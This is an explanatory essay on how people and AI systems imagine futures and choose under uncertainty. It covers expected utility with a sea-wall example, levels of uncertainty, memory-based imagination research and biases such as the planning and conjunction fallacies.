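# How people and AI imagine possible futures and choose good outcomes under uncertainty

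## What it means to choose before the outcome is known

Decision-making under uncertainty is choosing what to do without knowing how it will turn out. Nearly all choices are like this. A patient who agrees to an operation, a firm that builds a factory and a government that taxes carbon all act before they know the results, which depend partly on things they do not control. Philosophers and economists ask how people ought to make such choices, psychologists study how people do make them, and policy analysts and computer scientists build methods and machines for making them.

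In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) observed that people respond to an image of the future. To act on that image, they must infer what would happen if they did not intervene and what difference their intervention would make. Knight thought neither inference was reliable. People also misperceive the present and do not carry out their actions exactly as they imagined them, so error can enter at four points.

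### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, describes a decision in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the chooser can do. A state is a way the world might turn out that the chooser can't control and that affects the result. An outcome is what follows from an act in a given state. In the standard set-up, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, exactly one of the listed states will turn out to be true, and no state prevents the chooser from performing any of the acts.

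Suppose a town on a low coast must choose between three sea walls: a low wall, a high wall and a staged wall, which has foundations wide enough for a later council to raise it. The sea may rise slowly, moderately or fast. The table gives illustrative figures, in millions, for the net benefit of each wall, which is the flood damage it prevents minus its cost.

| | Slow rise | Middle rise | Fast rise |
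|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 60 | −80 |
| High wall | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Staged wall | 70 | 55 | 20 |

Each column is a scenario, one way the future could go, with no claim about how likely it is. The low wall does best if the rise is slow or middling, and the high wall does best if it is fast. The staged wall isn't the best in any column, so a council that picked one scenario and built the best wall for it would never build the staged one.

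To compare whole rows, the council also needs a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. A probability is a number between 0 and 1. Many theorists take it to measure how confident the chooser is that the state will come about. Others take it to be an objective chance, or the degree of confidence that the evidence warrants. The formal theory works with any of these readings. A utility is a number that measures how good or how preferable an outcome is.

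### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the value of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability and added up:

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o stands for each possible outcome, P(o if A) is the probability of that outcome if the chooser does A, and U(o) is its utility. According to expected utility theory, people should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The theory often fails to predict what people actually choose, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these failures do not settle whether its advice is good.

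Suppose the town counts each million as one unit of utility and gives a slow, middle and fast rise probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The low wall then scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × (−80) = 70, the high wall 43.5 and the staged wall 60.5, so the town should build the low wall. If the three rises are equally likely instead, the low wall scores 26.7, the high wall 45 and the staged wall 48.3. The town should then build the staged wall, even though it is not the best wall for any single future.

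A smaller shift can also change which wall is best. If the chance of a middle rise stays at 30 per cent and probability moves from a slow rise to a fast one, the low wall remains best only until the chance of a fast rise reaches about 17 per cent. The staged wall is best from there to about 41 per cent, and the high wall is best above that. So if the town's scientists cannot distinguish a 10 per cent chance of a fast rise from a 20 per cent chance, the council cannot use the formula to choose between the low wall and the staged wall.

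The answer also depends on the utilities, which money measures poorly. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra coin is worth less to a person the richer that person already is. A rich man, in his example, can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper cannot. The town may be like the pauper. If a loss of 80 million would bankrupt it, the council might give that outcome a utility of −200. Under the first set of probabilities, the low wall then scores 58 and the staged wall moves ahead of it with 60.5. This happens because the size of one gap between outcomes has changed, even though their order has not. Defenders of the theory therefore usually require a utility scale on which the sizes of the gaps are meaningful, although its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

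People disagree about what the scale measures. Bentham and the other classical utilitarians thought it measured pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it to measure strength of preference, and those preferences need not be selfish. This makes it difficult for a council to choose for many people at once, because individual preferences provide no common unit for comparing one resident's gain with another's loss.

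Decision theorists also disagree about what "supposing the chooser does A" means. Evidential decision theorists treat the act as evidence and ask how likely each outcome is given that evidence. Causal decision theorists count only what the act can bring about. The two approaches recommend different choices in unusual cases where an act is a sign of something it cannot influence, such as a prediction someone has already made about it. They agree about the wall, because choosing a wall gives no evidence about how fast the sea will rise.

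Why should anyone obey the formula? One argument looks to the long run, in which a policy of maximising expected utility tends to pay. It offers limited comfort to a town that builds one wall, once. The other argument starts from conditions on preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a short list of conditions, that person chooses exactly as someone maximising expected utility would. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, states the conditions as follows, here in plain words:

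- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into two gambles leaves their order as it was.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many steps lead to them.

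The well-known defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it will accept a series of trades, pay a little for the last one, and end up with the original item and less money. Completeness is harder to defend. Stefánsson remarks that it is plausible when the options are two pension plans, but much less so when they are curing cancer and ending poverty. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires it.

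The theorem also assumes that the person already has probabilities for the outcomes of each gamble. Frank Ramsey, and later Leonard Savage, derived the probabilities as well from a person's preferences, showing that anyone whose choices are consistent enough acts as if they had assigned definite probabilities. The town's council could therefore act as though it had probabilities, but this result gives it no reason to think they match how the sea will behave.

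### Degrees of not knowing

Most later writers start from Knight's distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. In a case of risk, the chooser knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. This knowledge can come from calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with fires. Nobody can say which building will burn, but an insurer with thousands of policies can say roughly how many will. The insurer can then treat fire losses as a regular cost, just as a champagne maker budgets for the bottles that burst. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory has no such group to consult, because the situation is too nearly unique. The manufacturer has only an estimate and some feeling for how far to trust it.

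Knight conceded that his distinction makes no difference to what a person does when facing one isolated case, because that person will turn an opinion into a fraction and treat it like any other probability. The town has only one wall to decide on, so it seems to be in this position. But Knight also held that action depends as much on confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself, which gives the council a reason to care where its fractions come from. A figure of 10 per cent produces the same total in the formula whether it rests on a century of records or on a guess, but only the guess could easily have been 20 per cent.

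Textbooks usually follow Luce and Raiffa (1957) in dividing decisions into those made under certainty, risk and uncertainty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of long-term policy analysis, quotes their definitions. Under certainty, each action leads to one outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful". In practice, whether a decision is made under risk or uncertainty depends on what a person can reasonably rely on. A patient may learn that an operation succeeded for 99 per cent of a million similar patients and still not know the true chance that it will succeed for them. Stefánsson counts this as a decision under risk, because the patient can sensibly act as if that chance were known.

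"Uncertainty" is also the everyday word for all of these conditions, so the narrower term "ambiguity" is useful when people know the possible outcomes but the evidence does not fix their probabilities. One of Knight's examples illustrates this. An urn holds red and black balls. One person knows that there are three red balls to every black one, and faces a risk. Another knows only that both colours are there. If forced to bet, the second person would have to treat the colours as equally likely, though no evidence shows that they are.

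Policy analysts wanted finer gradations. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) proposed a scale from complete knowledge to complete ignorance. The right-hand column of the table applies this scale to the town.

| Level | What people know | An example for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Everything, precisely: an ideal that nobody reaches | The exact height of the sea in every future year |
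| Statistical uncertainty | Probabilities that describe the matter adequately | The yearly chance of a given storm surge, from long tide records |
| Scenario uncertainty | A range of possible outcomes, without probabilities | Slow, middle and fast rise, with no odds on any of them |
| Recognised ignorance | That they do not understand the mechanisms, and have a weak basis even for scenarios | How the coast itself will shift once the sea is much higher |
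| Total ignorance | Not even that there is something they do not know | A hazard that has occurred to nobody |

Statistical uncertainty corresponds roughly to risk. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that ambiguity could cover every level below statistical uncertainty, and that the scale could gain an extra level for evidence that supports a range of probabilities but no single figure. An example is a probability "somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent", a range wide enough to affect the town's decision about the wall.

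Walker and colleagues separate the level of an uncertainty from its nature. Uncertainty can come from gaps in knowledge, which research may close, or from variation in the thing itself, such as the weather or human behaviour, which more research may not reduce. The difference affects whether waiting is worthwhile. A few more years of study could narrow the estimates of sea-level rise, but the council still will not know which winter will bring the worst storm. Research can also uncover complications nobody had suspected and leave people less sure than before.

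Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes the forces that shape the future, what probabilities to give the model's key variables, and how to value the outcomes. The town could have all three problems. Its engineers may disagree about how waves behave against a higher wall, its scientists about the odds of a fast rise in sea level, and its residents about how much flooding they would accept to keep their sea view. The 2003 scale covers what analysts know about the system and deliberately leaves out the third item, how policymakers value the outcomes.

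Writers disagree about where deep uncertainty begins. Under RAND's definition, a dispute about probabilities is enough. Marchau and Walker, who wrote the opening chapter of a 2019 handbook on the subject with two colleagues, use a numbered scheme in which a few plausible futures without probabilities make a Level 3 problem. Deep uncertainty starts at Level 4, where people face a great many plausible futures or know only that they don't know what will happen. Under that scheme, the three-column table has too few futures to count as deep uncertainty. A real coastal town would have to consider many possible rates of sea-level rise, several flood models and a population whose wishes will change over the life of the wall.

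Unawareness is different again, because a person can be unsure how likely a possibility is only after thinking of it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility if that person could factor it into the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A person may be unaware of a state, an outcome or an option. Solar geo-engineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, probably has consequences that nobody has considered, and there are probably responses to climate change that nobody has thought of. The town's table has no row for moving the lowest streets inland, and if nobody has thought of that option, adjusting the probabilities will not add it.

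Planners can also leave out things they could have thought of. Marchau and Walker recount that most forecasts of passenger traffic through the Channel Tunnel left out both competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast. Forecasters could easily have imagined competition from ferries, so at least part of the omission was neglect rather than unawareness. The effect on the calculation is the same either way, because a future left out of the table has no weight in the total.

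### The working parts of a choice

Expected utility only compares acts, and it needs a finished table to do so. Somebody first has to construct the futures, by imagining them, running a model, or both. The chooser then has to follow each course of action through its later steps. The staged wall's 20 million under a fast rise, for instance, depends on some future council finding the money to raise it. The next step is to judge how likely each future is and how good or bad it would be. These judgements draw on different kinds of knowledge, since a tide gauge helps in estimating likelihood but not in deciding what a beach is worth. Choosing then requires a rule, which can be expected utility or an alternative, and some alternatives don't use probabilities. After the choice, the council reviews its plan as measurements of the sea arrive, and keeps it or changes it.

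People seldom go through these parts in order. Knight compared everyday decisions to recalling a forgotten name. The mind wanders over much that is irrelevant, and then the person finds the matter settled. Machines can do much of the same work, and two kinds of AI system are important here. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training enables it to answer questions, describe possible futures, state probabilities and, with the right tools, carry out tasks. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to collect more reward over time. The reward plays the role of utility in the formula, except that the agent's designers usually decide what earns it.

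## How people construct an imagined future

A councillor comparing sea walls may picture water running down the harbour street one winter morning twenty years from now. Psychologists call this episodic simulation, which means imagining a specific personal event by recombining pieces of memory. *Implicit Memory, Constructive Memory, and Imagining the Future* (Schacter, 2019) distinguishes simulation from predicting how likely an event is, setting a goal, and planning the steps towards that goal. The councillor can picture the flooded street in detail without knowing how likely the flood is.

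### From a cue to a scene

Episodic simulation begins with a cue, such as the word "flood" in a report a councillor is reading. The councillor retrieves fragments from memory, such as the street, a baker who works there, and sandbags from a storm in another town. The councillor then binds these fragments into one scene, placing each thing relative to the others, and elaborates it with sounds, smells and what people do. The scene may also bring a feeling, perhaps dread, that sways the councillor's vote.

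*The Future of Memory* (Schacter, Addis and colleagues, 2012) reviews experiments in which people felt more intense emotion when anticipating an event than when looking back on one. People also imagine events in the near future with more sensory detail than distant ones. A flood several decades away may therefore feel less real to a council than next year's tax bill.

Schacter and Addis (2007), in *The cognitive neuroscience of constructive memory*, proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis to explain why people use memory to imagine the future. According to the hypothesis, memories of personal events provide the details for imagined ones, and people can combine these details in new ways because they rebuild a memory from pieces instead of replaying a recording. The same flexibility sometimes leads people to mistake what they imagined for what happened.

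Demis Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire emphasized a different step, which they called scene construction. To remember a wedding, imagine a flood or picture an invented castle that belongs to no particular time, a person has to assemble sights, general knowledge and context into a coherent space. Both camps agree that imagining means putting parts together, but they disagree about what the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, contributes. If it mainly recombines personal memories, people who lose those memories should have little to imagine with, whereas if it mainly provides the space, people with a damaged hippocampus should have the parts of a scene but fail to fit them together.

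### What amnesic patients can imagine

A motorcycle accident left a patient known as KC unable to recall a single event from his own past. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him in the early 1980s what he would be doing the next day, KC could not say. His brain damage was widespread, so his case could not show which region was responsible.

*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) reports a more exact test. The researchers asked five amnesic men with damage mainly to the hippocampus, and ten matched controls, to imagine ten scenes. Seven were commonplace, such as a beach or a pub, and three were events that might happen to the person, such as next Christmas. Participants had to invent something new, and a card on the desk reminded them of the task. The researchers scored each description for overall richness. They also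 scored spatial coherence, using the statements participants picked to describe their experience, such as "it was a collection of separate images".

The table gives the main results, along with those of a later patient, Jon, who took the same test.

| Participants | Richness (0 to 60) | Spatial coherence (−6 to +6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten controls, average | 45.1 | 3.7 |
| Five patients with damage from adulthood, average | 27.5 | 0.1 |
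| P03, one of the five | 20.3 | −1.3 |
| Jon, with damage from infancy | 42.8 | 3.1 |

To check whether the patients merely lacked material for a scene, the researchers gave one of them suitable pictures, sounds and smells. His scores did not improve. This favours scene construction, because he had the elements and still could not combine them, but the result comes from only one man. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reports that a new group of seven amnesic patients also produced less vivid and more fragmented scenes than controls.

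One of the original five, P01, imagined as well as the best controls, though he had lost nearly half the volume of each hippocampus and had almost no reliable memories of his own life. Neither hypothesis easily explains this, because he seemed to lack both the memories to recombine and much of the structure that supposedly builds the scene. The remaining tissue in his right hippocampus may partly explain his performance, since brain scans showed that activity rose there when he constructed scenes.

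Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, looked for someone similar to P01 and found Jon, who was 28. He had breathing problems after a very premature birth and had lost about half of each hippocampus. Jon scored close to the controls, but he said he had to work at the task, starting from one point and filling in the details, whereas P01 said that a scene came to him "in one shot".

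Researchers have disagreed about HC, another patient with early damage. A team in Ontario reported that she was impaired at imagining her future. Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem then tested her in London against 14 controls and found no significant deficit, even when they used the Ontario scoring method (*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, 2011). They suspected that the earlier result was due to the test, which had only four trials, single-word cues such as "coffee" and a five-minute limit. But the London test could easily have missed a modest deficit, because it involved one patient and only three personal future events. On those events she scored 42.5 against the controls' average of 47.1, about one and a half standard deviations lower, although she scored slightly above their average on invented scenes.

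Hurley and colleagues suggest that people like HC succeed by using general knowledge of how the world works, without truly visualising a scene. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (Comrie, Frank and Kay, 2022) describes a patient who fits this suggestion. He had long-standing hippocampal damage and built complex scenes "bit by bit", and his remaining hippocampal tissue did not become active as the hippocampus did in controls. Other people also rely on general knowledge to imagine the future. In a study that Schacter and colleagues review, patients with semantic dementia, who lose their knowledge of facts and concepts, described their past in normal detail but gave too little detail when imagining their future.

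In a further challenge, Larry Squire's group reported in 2010 that patients with hippocampal damage imagined future events in normal detail. But these patients could still recall their distant past, so they had old memories to draw on, which imagining the future requires under Schacter and Addis's hypothesis. Mullally and Maguire object that most of the patients were not really amnesic.

Imagining how the past could have gone differently also requires a person to depart from the facts. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) told six amnesic patients and ten controls a story about a man named Noel who survives a plane crash, then asked them to change an event and describe how the day could have gone. Every patient produced coherent, logical and new alternatives, but the patients reported fragmented images while doing so. When asked to choose from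 a list the changes that Noel would dwell on, patients picked an average of 1.5 that required picturing a space and 3.0 that did not. Controls picked about the same number of each.

The task was easy for both groups, and the story was about someone else, so the result may not extend to a patient's own life. Even so, it shows that adults who suffer hippocampal damage don't necessarily lose the ability to reason about alternatives, though they usually lose much of the richness and coherence of imagined scenes. The councillor would normally use both abilities together, but a person with such damage may be able to work out that a higher wall would have kept the street dry without being able to picture the street.

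### One network for memory and imagination

Brain scans of healthy people point to the same link between memory and imagination. In *Remembering the past and imagining the future*, Addis, Wong and Schacter (2007) showed participants a noun for 20 seconds and asked them to remember a past event or imagine a future one within a set period (a week, a year, or 5 to 20 years). Participants pressed a button once they had an event in mind and spent the rest of the time elaborating it, so the researchers could analyse construction and elaboration separately.

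Compared with control tasks, remembering and imagining raised activity in mostly the same regions, including the inner parts of the temporal and frontal lobes and areas near the midline at the back of the brain. Karl Szpunar and colleagues found a similar overlap that year. These regions largely coincide with the default network, which is more active when people rest than when they concentrate on a demanding task. This is probably because people at rest think about their past and future.

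During the construction stage, the hippocampus was more active for future events than for past ones. Schacter and Addis attribute this to the extra work of recombining details. The difference may have little to do with the future itself, because these experiments compared imagined future events with remembered past ones. When Addis and colleagues later asked people to imagine events that might have happened in the past, they saw almost the same activity as for imagined future events. In other studies, participants prepared their future events before entering the scanner, and the hippocampus was more active for real memories than for the prepared events. The extra activity therefore seems to come from constructing a new event.

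### Training people to imagine in more detail

Overlapping brain activity doesn't prove that people use memories when they imagine. Schacter's group had also relied on the finding that older adults give fewer specific details than younger ones about both past and imagined events, which suggested that a failing memory reduces the detail in both. The group later found that older adults also give fewer details when describing a picture in front of them. That task requires no memory of past events, so the age difference may just reflect how older adults talk.

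In 2014, Kevin Madore, Brendan Gaesser and Schacter tried to change how people used memory. Participants watched a short video of an everyday scene. Some then answered questions that made them recall the people, the actions and the arrangement of objects in detail. Others gave only their general impressions. *Memory Specificity Training for Depression and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* gives the examples of asking what colour a woman's hair was and asking whether the participant liked the video.

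Afterwards, everyone remembered past events, imagined future ones and described pictures. The detailed questioning increased the number of specific details in both memories and imagined events, for young and old people, but made no difference to descriptions of pictures. If it had only made people more talkative, their picture descriptions should have become longer too. This is good evidence that healthy people draw on memory when they imagine. It doesn't show which of the two hypotheses is right, because practice at recalling where objects stood could help people build a scene as much as it helps them retrieve fragments.

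### How imagining a later reward changes a choice

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. A common formula for it is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and k measures how steeply that person discounts. Suppose someone will receive $100 in 30 days. With k at 0.02 per day, the money is worth $62.50 to them today. If k falls to 0.01, it is worth about $77, and they will turn down an immediate $70 that they would have taken at the higher k.

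Vividly imagining future events tends to lower k, the rate at which people discount delayed rewards. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a cue for a personal event, such as a holiday in a month, imagines it for a few seconds, and then chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) reports that 44 people aged 13 to 16 chose less impulsively after such cues. The average change was 0.44 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a small to medium effect. *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026) describes the average effect in meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, as moderate.

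The comparison group affects how large the benefit looks. *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology* (Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2019) points out that many studies ask control participants to think about recent events, but "recent" has meant anything from the previous day to 12 days ago. Recalling the past can also lead people to think about the future, which would blur the difference between the groups. Recalling a detailed memory seems to do little for patience on its own, even though the same process helps people build the imagined event. In the three experiments in *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024), remembering personal events lowered discounting on some measures and in some conditions but not others.

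Chen and colleagues tabulate 21 results from people who use tobacco, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine. Discounting fell in 17 of these results. The largest study, with 210 smokers, was one of the four that found no significant change. In the other three, demand for the drug or its use still fell, so imagining the future may help in some way other than by making people more patient about money. Few studies have tested whether a change in discounting comes first and causes the change in drug use.

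Imagining the harm that drug use causes, or imagining health goals, sometimes reduced demand for the drug more than imagining ordinary pleasant scenes did. It did not lower discounting more than pleasant scenes did, and in one study it raised discounting. Outside the laboratory, drinkers in one experiment who received text messages twice a day reminding them to imagine future events drank less. In another study, many participants did not keep up the imagination exercise.

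Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, offer a theory of why imagining the future might make people more patient. In their model, people discount future rewards consistently but give no weight to rewards beyond the period they have imagined. They cite a study in which people continued a story about a man thinking about his future. Heroin users looked ahead nine days on average, while comparable people who did not use heroin looked ahead 4.7 years. If the model is right, a councillor who imagines only the next ten years will count the full cost of a high wall but none of the flooding it prevents in year forty, even if that councillor is patient about money.

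## Which futures come to mind and how imagining them misleads

A councillor can only picture the futures that occur to them. The town could build a wall, restore a salt marsh, put its houses on stilts or move the lowest streets inland, and nobody can consider every possibility. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research on how people narrow down the options. They found that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable, and suggest that this habit exists mainly to help people make decisions.

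### How likelihood and value combine

In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked one group of people for the average or ideal amount of 40 everyday things, and another group for the first number that came to mind. For daily hours of television, people put the average at 3.38 and the ideal at 1.63, while the first number to come to mind averaged 2.87. The first number fell between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 things, about twice as many as expected by chance.

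In a second experiment, 400 people learned about an invented hobby called flubbing. They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount. When doctors warned against long sessions, the first number to come to mind averaged 34 minutes, and when doctors recommended them it averaged 60. Estimates of the average time differed much less, at 41 and 49 minutes. Multiplying how common an amount was by how good it was predicted the answers better than adding the two:

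chance that x comes to mind ∝ (how common x is) × (how good x is)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If options follow the same pattern as these amounts, people will seldom think of an excellent but unusual one. Suppose that, on invented scales from 0 to 1, building a wall scores 0.6 for how common it is and 0.5 for how good it is, while moving streets inland scores 0.05 and 0.9. Adding each option's scores gives similar totals, 1.1 and 0.95, but multiplying them gives 0.3 and 0.045, so councillors would think of the wall almost seven times as often.

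When people think of options, they also seem to rely on how good each one has usually been, even when the present case is unusual. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people to choose a dinner after imaginary dental surgery that ruled out seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. Of the foods that came to mind, 66 per cent scored above the midpoint for how much the person generally liked them, but only 49 per cent for how well they suited that evening. People then used the evening's restrictions to choose among the few foods they had thought of.

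This shortcut saves a lot of effort. In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, Morris and colleagues found that an agent did best by considering between 2 and 12 of them, as long as past value was an imperfect guide to present value. But the shortcut can mislead people in unfamiliar circumstances. A council whose sea walls have always held will think of walls first, even if changes in the sea are about to make them a poor choice.

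Value cannot fully explain which options come to mind, because people asked to think of a crime are more likely to think of murder than jaywalking. Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind?*, propose that people search along whichever features matter most for the kind of thing they are thinking about. For zoo animals, these include how dangerous or striking the animal is. Across seven categories, the features that people found easiest to use when listing examples also tended to predict which examples came to mind (a correlation of 0.61). People may therefore favor good options when choosing what to do because value matters for that task. When they are thinking about threats, a terrible future could come to mind just as easily.

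### Imagined events seem likelier

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people imagine how a situation could unfold and judge an outcome's probability by how easily they can imagine reaching it. This is related to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation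 to a major post-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference.

The effect does not always appear. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026), students listed personal goals and rated their chances of achieving them on a scale from 0 to 6. One group then vividly imagined achieving nine goals, three times each. Immediately afterwards, these students rated success no more likely than students who had searched for rotated letters. Ten minutes later, they rated it 0.31 points lower, after adjusting for their original ratings. By then they also found success harder to picture, perhaps because of the repetition, so the result may still fit the simulation heuristic. The study had 187 participants in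 four groups and did not directly repeat Carroll's experiments, but it shows that imagining success does not reliably raise confidence.

The heuristic also implies that people will underrate what they cannot imagine. Kitzmann and Mistele recount in *The Availability Heuristic* that the geographer Robert Kates observed this in 1962 among people managing flood risks, who treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. A council that does the same will give too little weight to a fast rise in sea level, however carefully it does the arithmetic afterwards.

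### Detail makes a story more convincing

Adding detail to a story can make it easier to believe, but it can never make the story more probable. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a harbour has a 5 per cent chance of flooding next year, and one flood in five would come from a storm that breaks the sluice gate. The chance of that specific kind of flood is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. Anyone who thinks it is more likely than a flood of any kind commits the conjunction fallacy.

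Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known example in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned about social justice as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, which is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in forecasts. One group gave a typical probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, while another group gave 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

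The earthquake provides a cause, which makes the flood easier to imagine. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links, so an extra step can make the ending seem more likely. Researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times but disagree about what it means. Some participants may take "probable" to mean "plausible", or assume that "bank teller" on its own means a bank teller who is not a feminist. Wording does affect the error rate, which fell from 65 to 25 per cent in a similar problem about heart attacks when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 people fitted each description.

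### Plans leave out the obstacles

A plan is a story about the future in which each step leads to the next. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has overrun. This is called the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students estimated 34 days on average and took 55. When they were asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, their average estimate was still only 49 days.

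One explanation is that people imagine a plan's steps but not the interruptions. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar preference for the ordinary when they asked people to complete the words "If only..." on behalf of a family whose father had died in a car accident. In the version where he took an unusual route home, 33 people began by changing the route. In the version where he took his usual route but left work early, only 8 did. People readily replaced a surprising event with a normal one, but rarely introduced a surprise. A planner who imagines the future this way will leave out the surprises that make plans fail.

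Small risks add up quickly. If a wall project has 20 independent steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of going to schedule, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A planner who checks each step separately will find nothing alarming and can miss the high risk that at least one step will slip.

In 2005, Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued instead that people often remember past tasks as shorter than they were, and so make poor predictions even when they consult their experience. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A reminder of past tasks would help people who ignore them, but people who misremember how long those tasks took would need written records.

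### People misjudge how outcomes will feel

Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who study how people predict their own feelings (affective forecasting), argue that people who imagine a future event usually overestimate how strongly and for how long it will affect them. People picture the event and leave out the rest of life, which will soon compete for their attention. They also fail to foresee how well they will explain away a disappointment.

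Regret, in the everyday sense of wishing one had acted differently, is a good example. Kahneman and Tversky described two travellers who reach the airport 30 minutes late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who would be more upset, 96 per cent of students chose the man who had missed his flight by five minutes. In 2004, Gilbert and colleagues compared the regret people expected to feel with the regret of subway riders who had missed trains. Riders overestimated how much more regret they would feel after a near miss than after a clear one.

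Researchers still dispute how large the general error is. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that many studies had asked people to predict their feelings about an event but later asked how they felt in general. When both questions concerned the event, predictions of intensity were fairly accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error also appears in studies without this flaw. If they are right, a council that imagines residents' anger at losing their sea view may count that anger too heavily against the high wall, because it is picturing the first month and not the tenth year.

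### When nobody can picture the forecast

Being able to imagine a future easily can mislead people, but Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* that people also need this ease in order to act. Banks, firms and governments commission detailed models of climate change and often do little with them. The paper attributes this partly to decision-makers' inability to turn the output into a future they can think through.

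One proposal sets out four conditions that help a modelled future guide action. Individuals must be able to imagine it, and it needs a storyline in which causes lead to consequences. An organisation has to discuss and rehearse it until its members share it. It also has to make sense within their culture, including what they regard as realistic or responsible. The proposal draws on existing studies and offers no new data, so how the four conditions fit together is still a hypothesis.

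One experiment they cite found that people who vividly imagined climate-related risks judged those risks to be greater and acted in more environmentally friendly ways. This supports the link between imagination and action. But Carroll's experiments also give reason to expect the rise in perceived risk, which would presumably occur whether or not the risk was real. It improves judgement only if people had underestimated the danger. Pendleton and colleagues accept that how easily people imagine a future can differ from how well the evidence supports it. They recommend labelling which parts of a scenario exercise come from observation, which from models and which from imagination.

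It is also unclear which futures are easiest to imagine. Pendleton and colleagues expect familiar, gradual change to be easier to imagine than abrupt, unprecedented change. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to favour stories built around dramatic events and to underestimate slow change, though they noted that research was lacking. The town's councillors may therefore neglect a fast rise in sea level, on the first view, or a slow one, on the second. It is safer to use vivid scenes to make sure the council considers every column of its table, and to take the probabilities from tide records and climate models.

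### Remedies and their evidence

The best-supported of the common remedies is to look at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman often described a team he was on that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years. A colleague then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable groups had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not used these facts in his own estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

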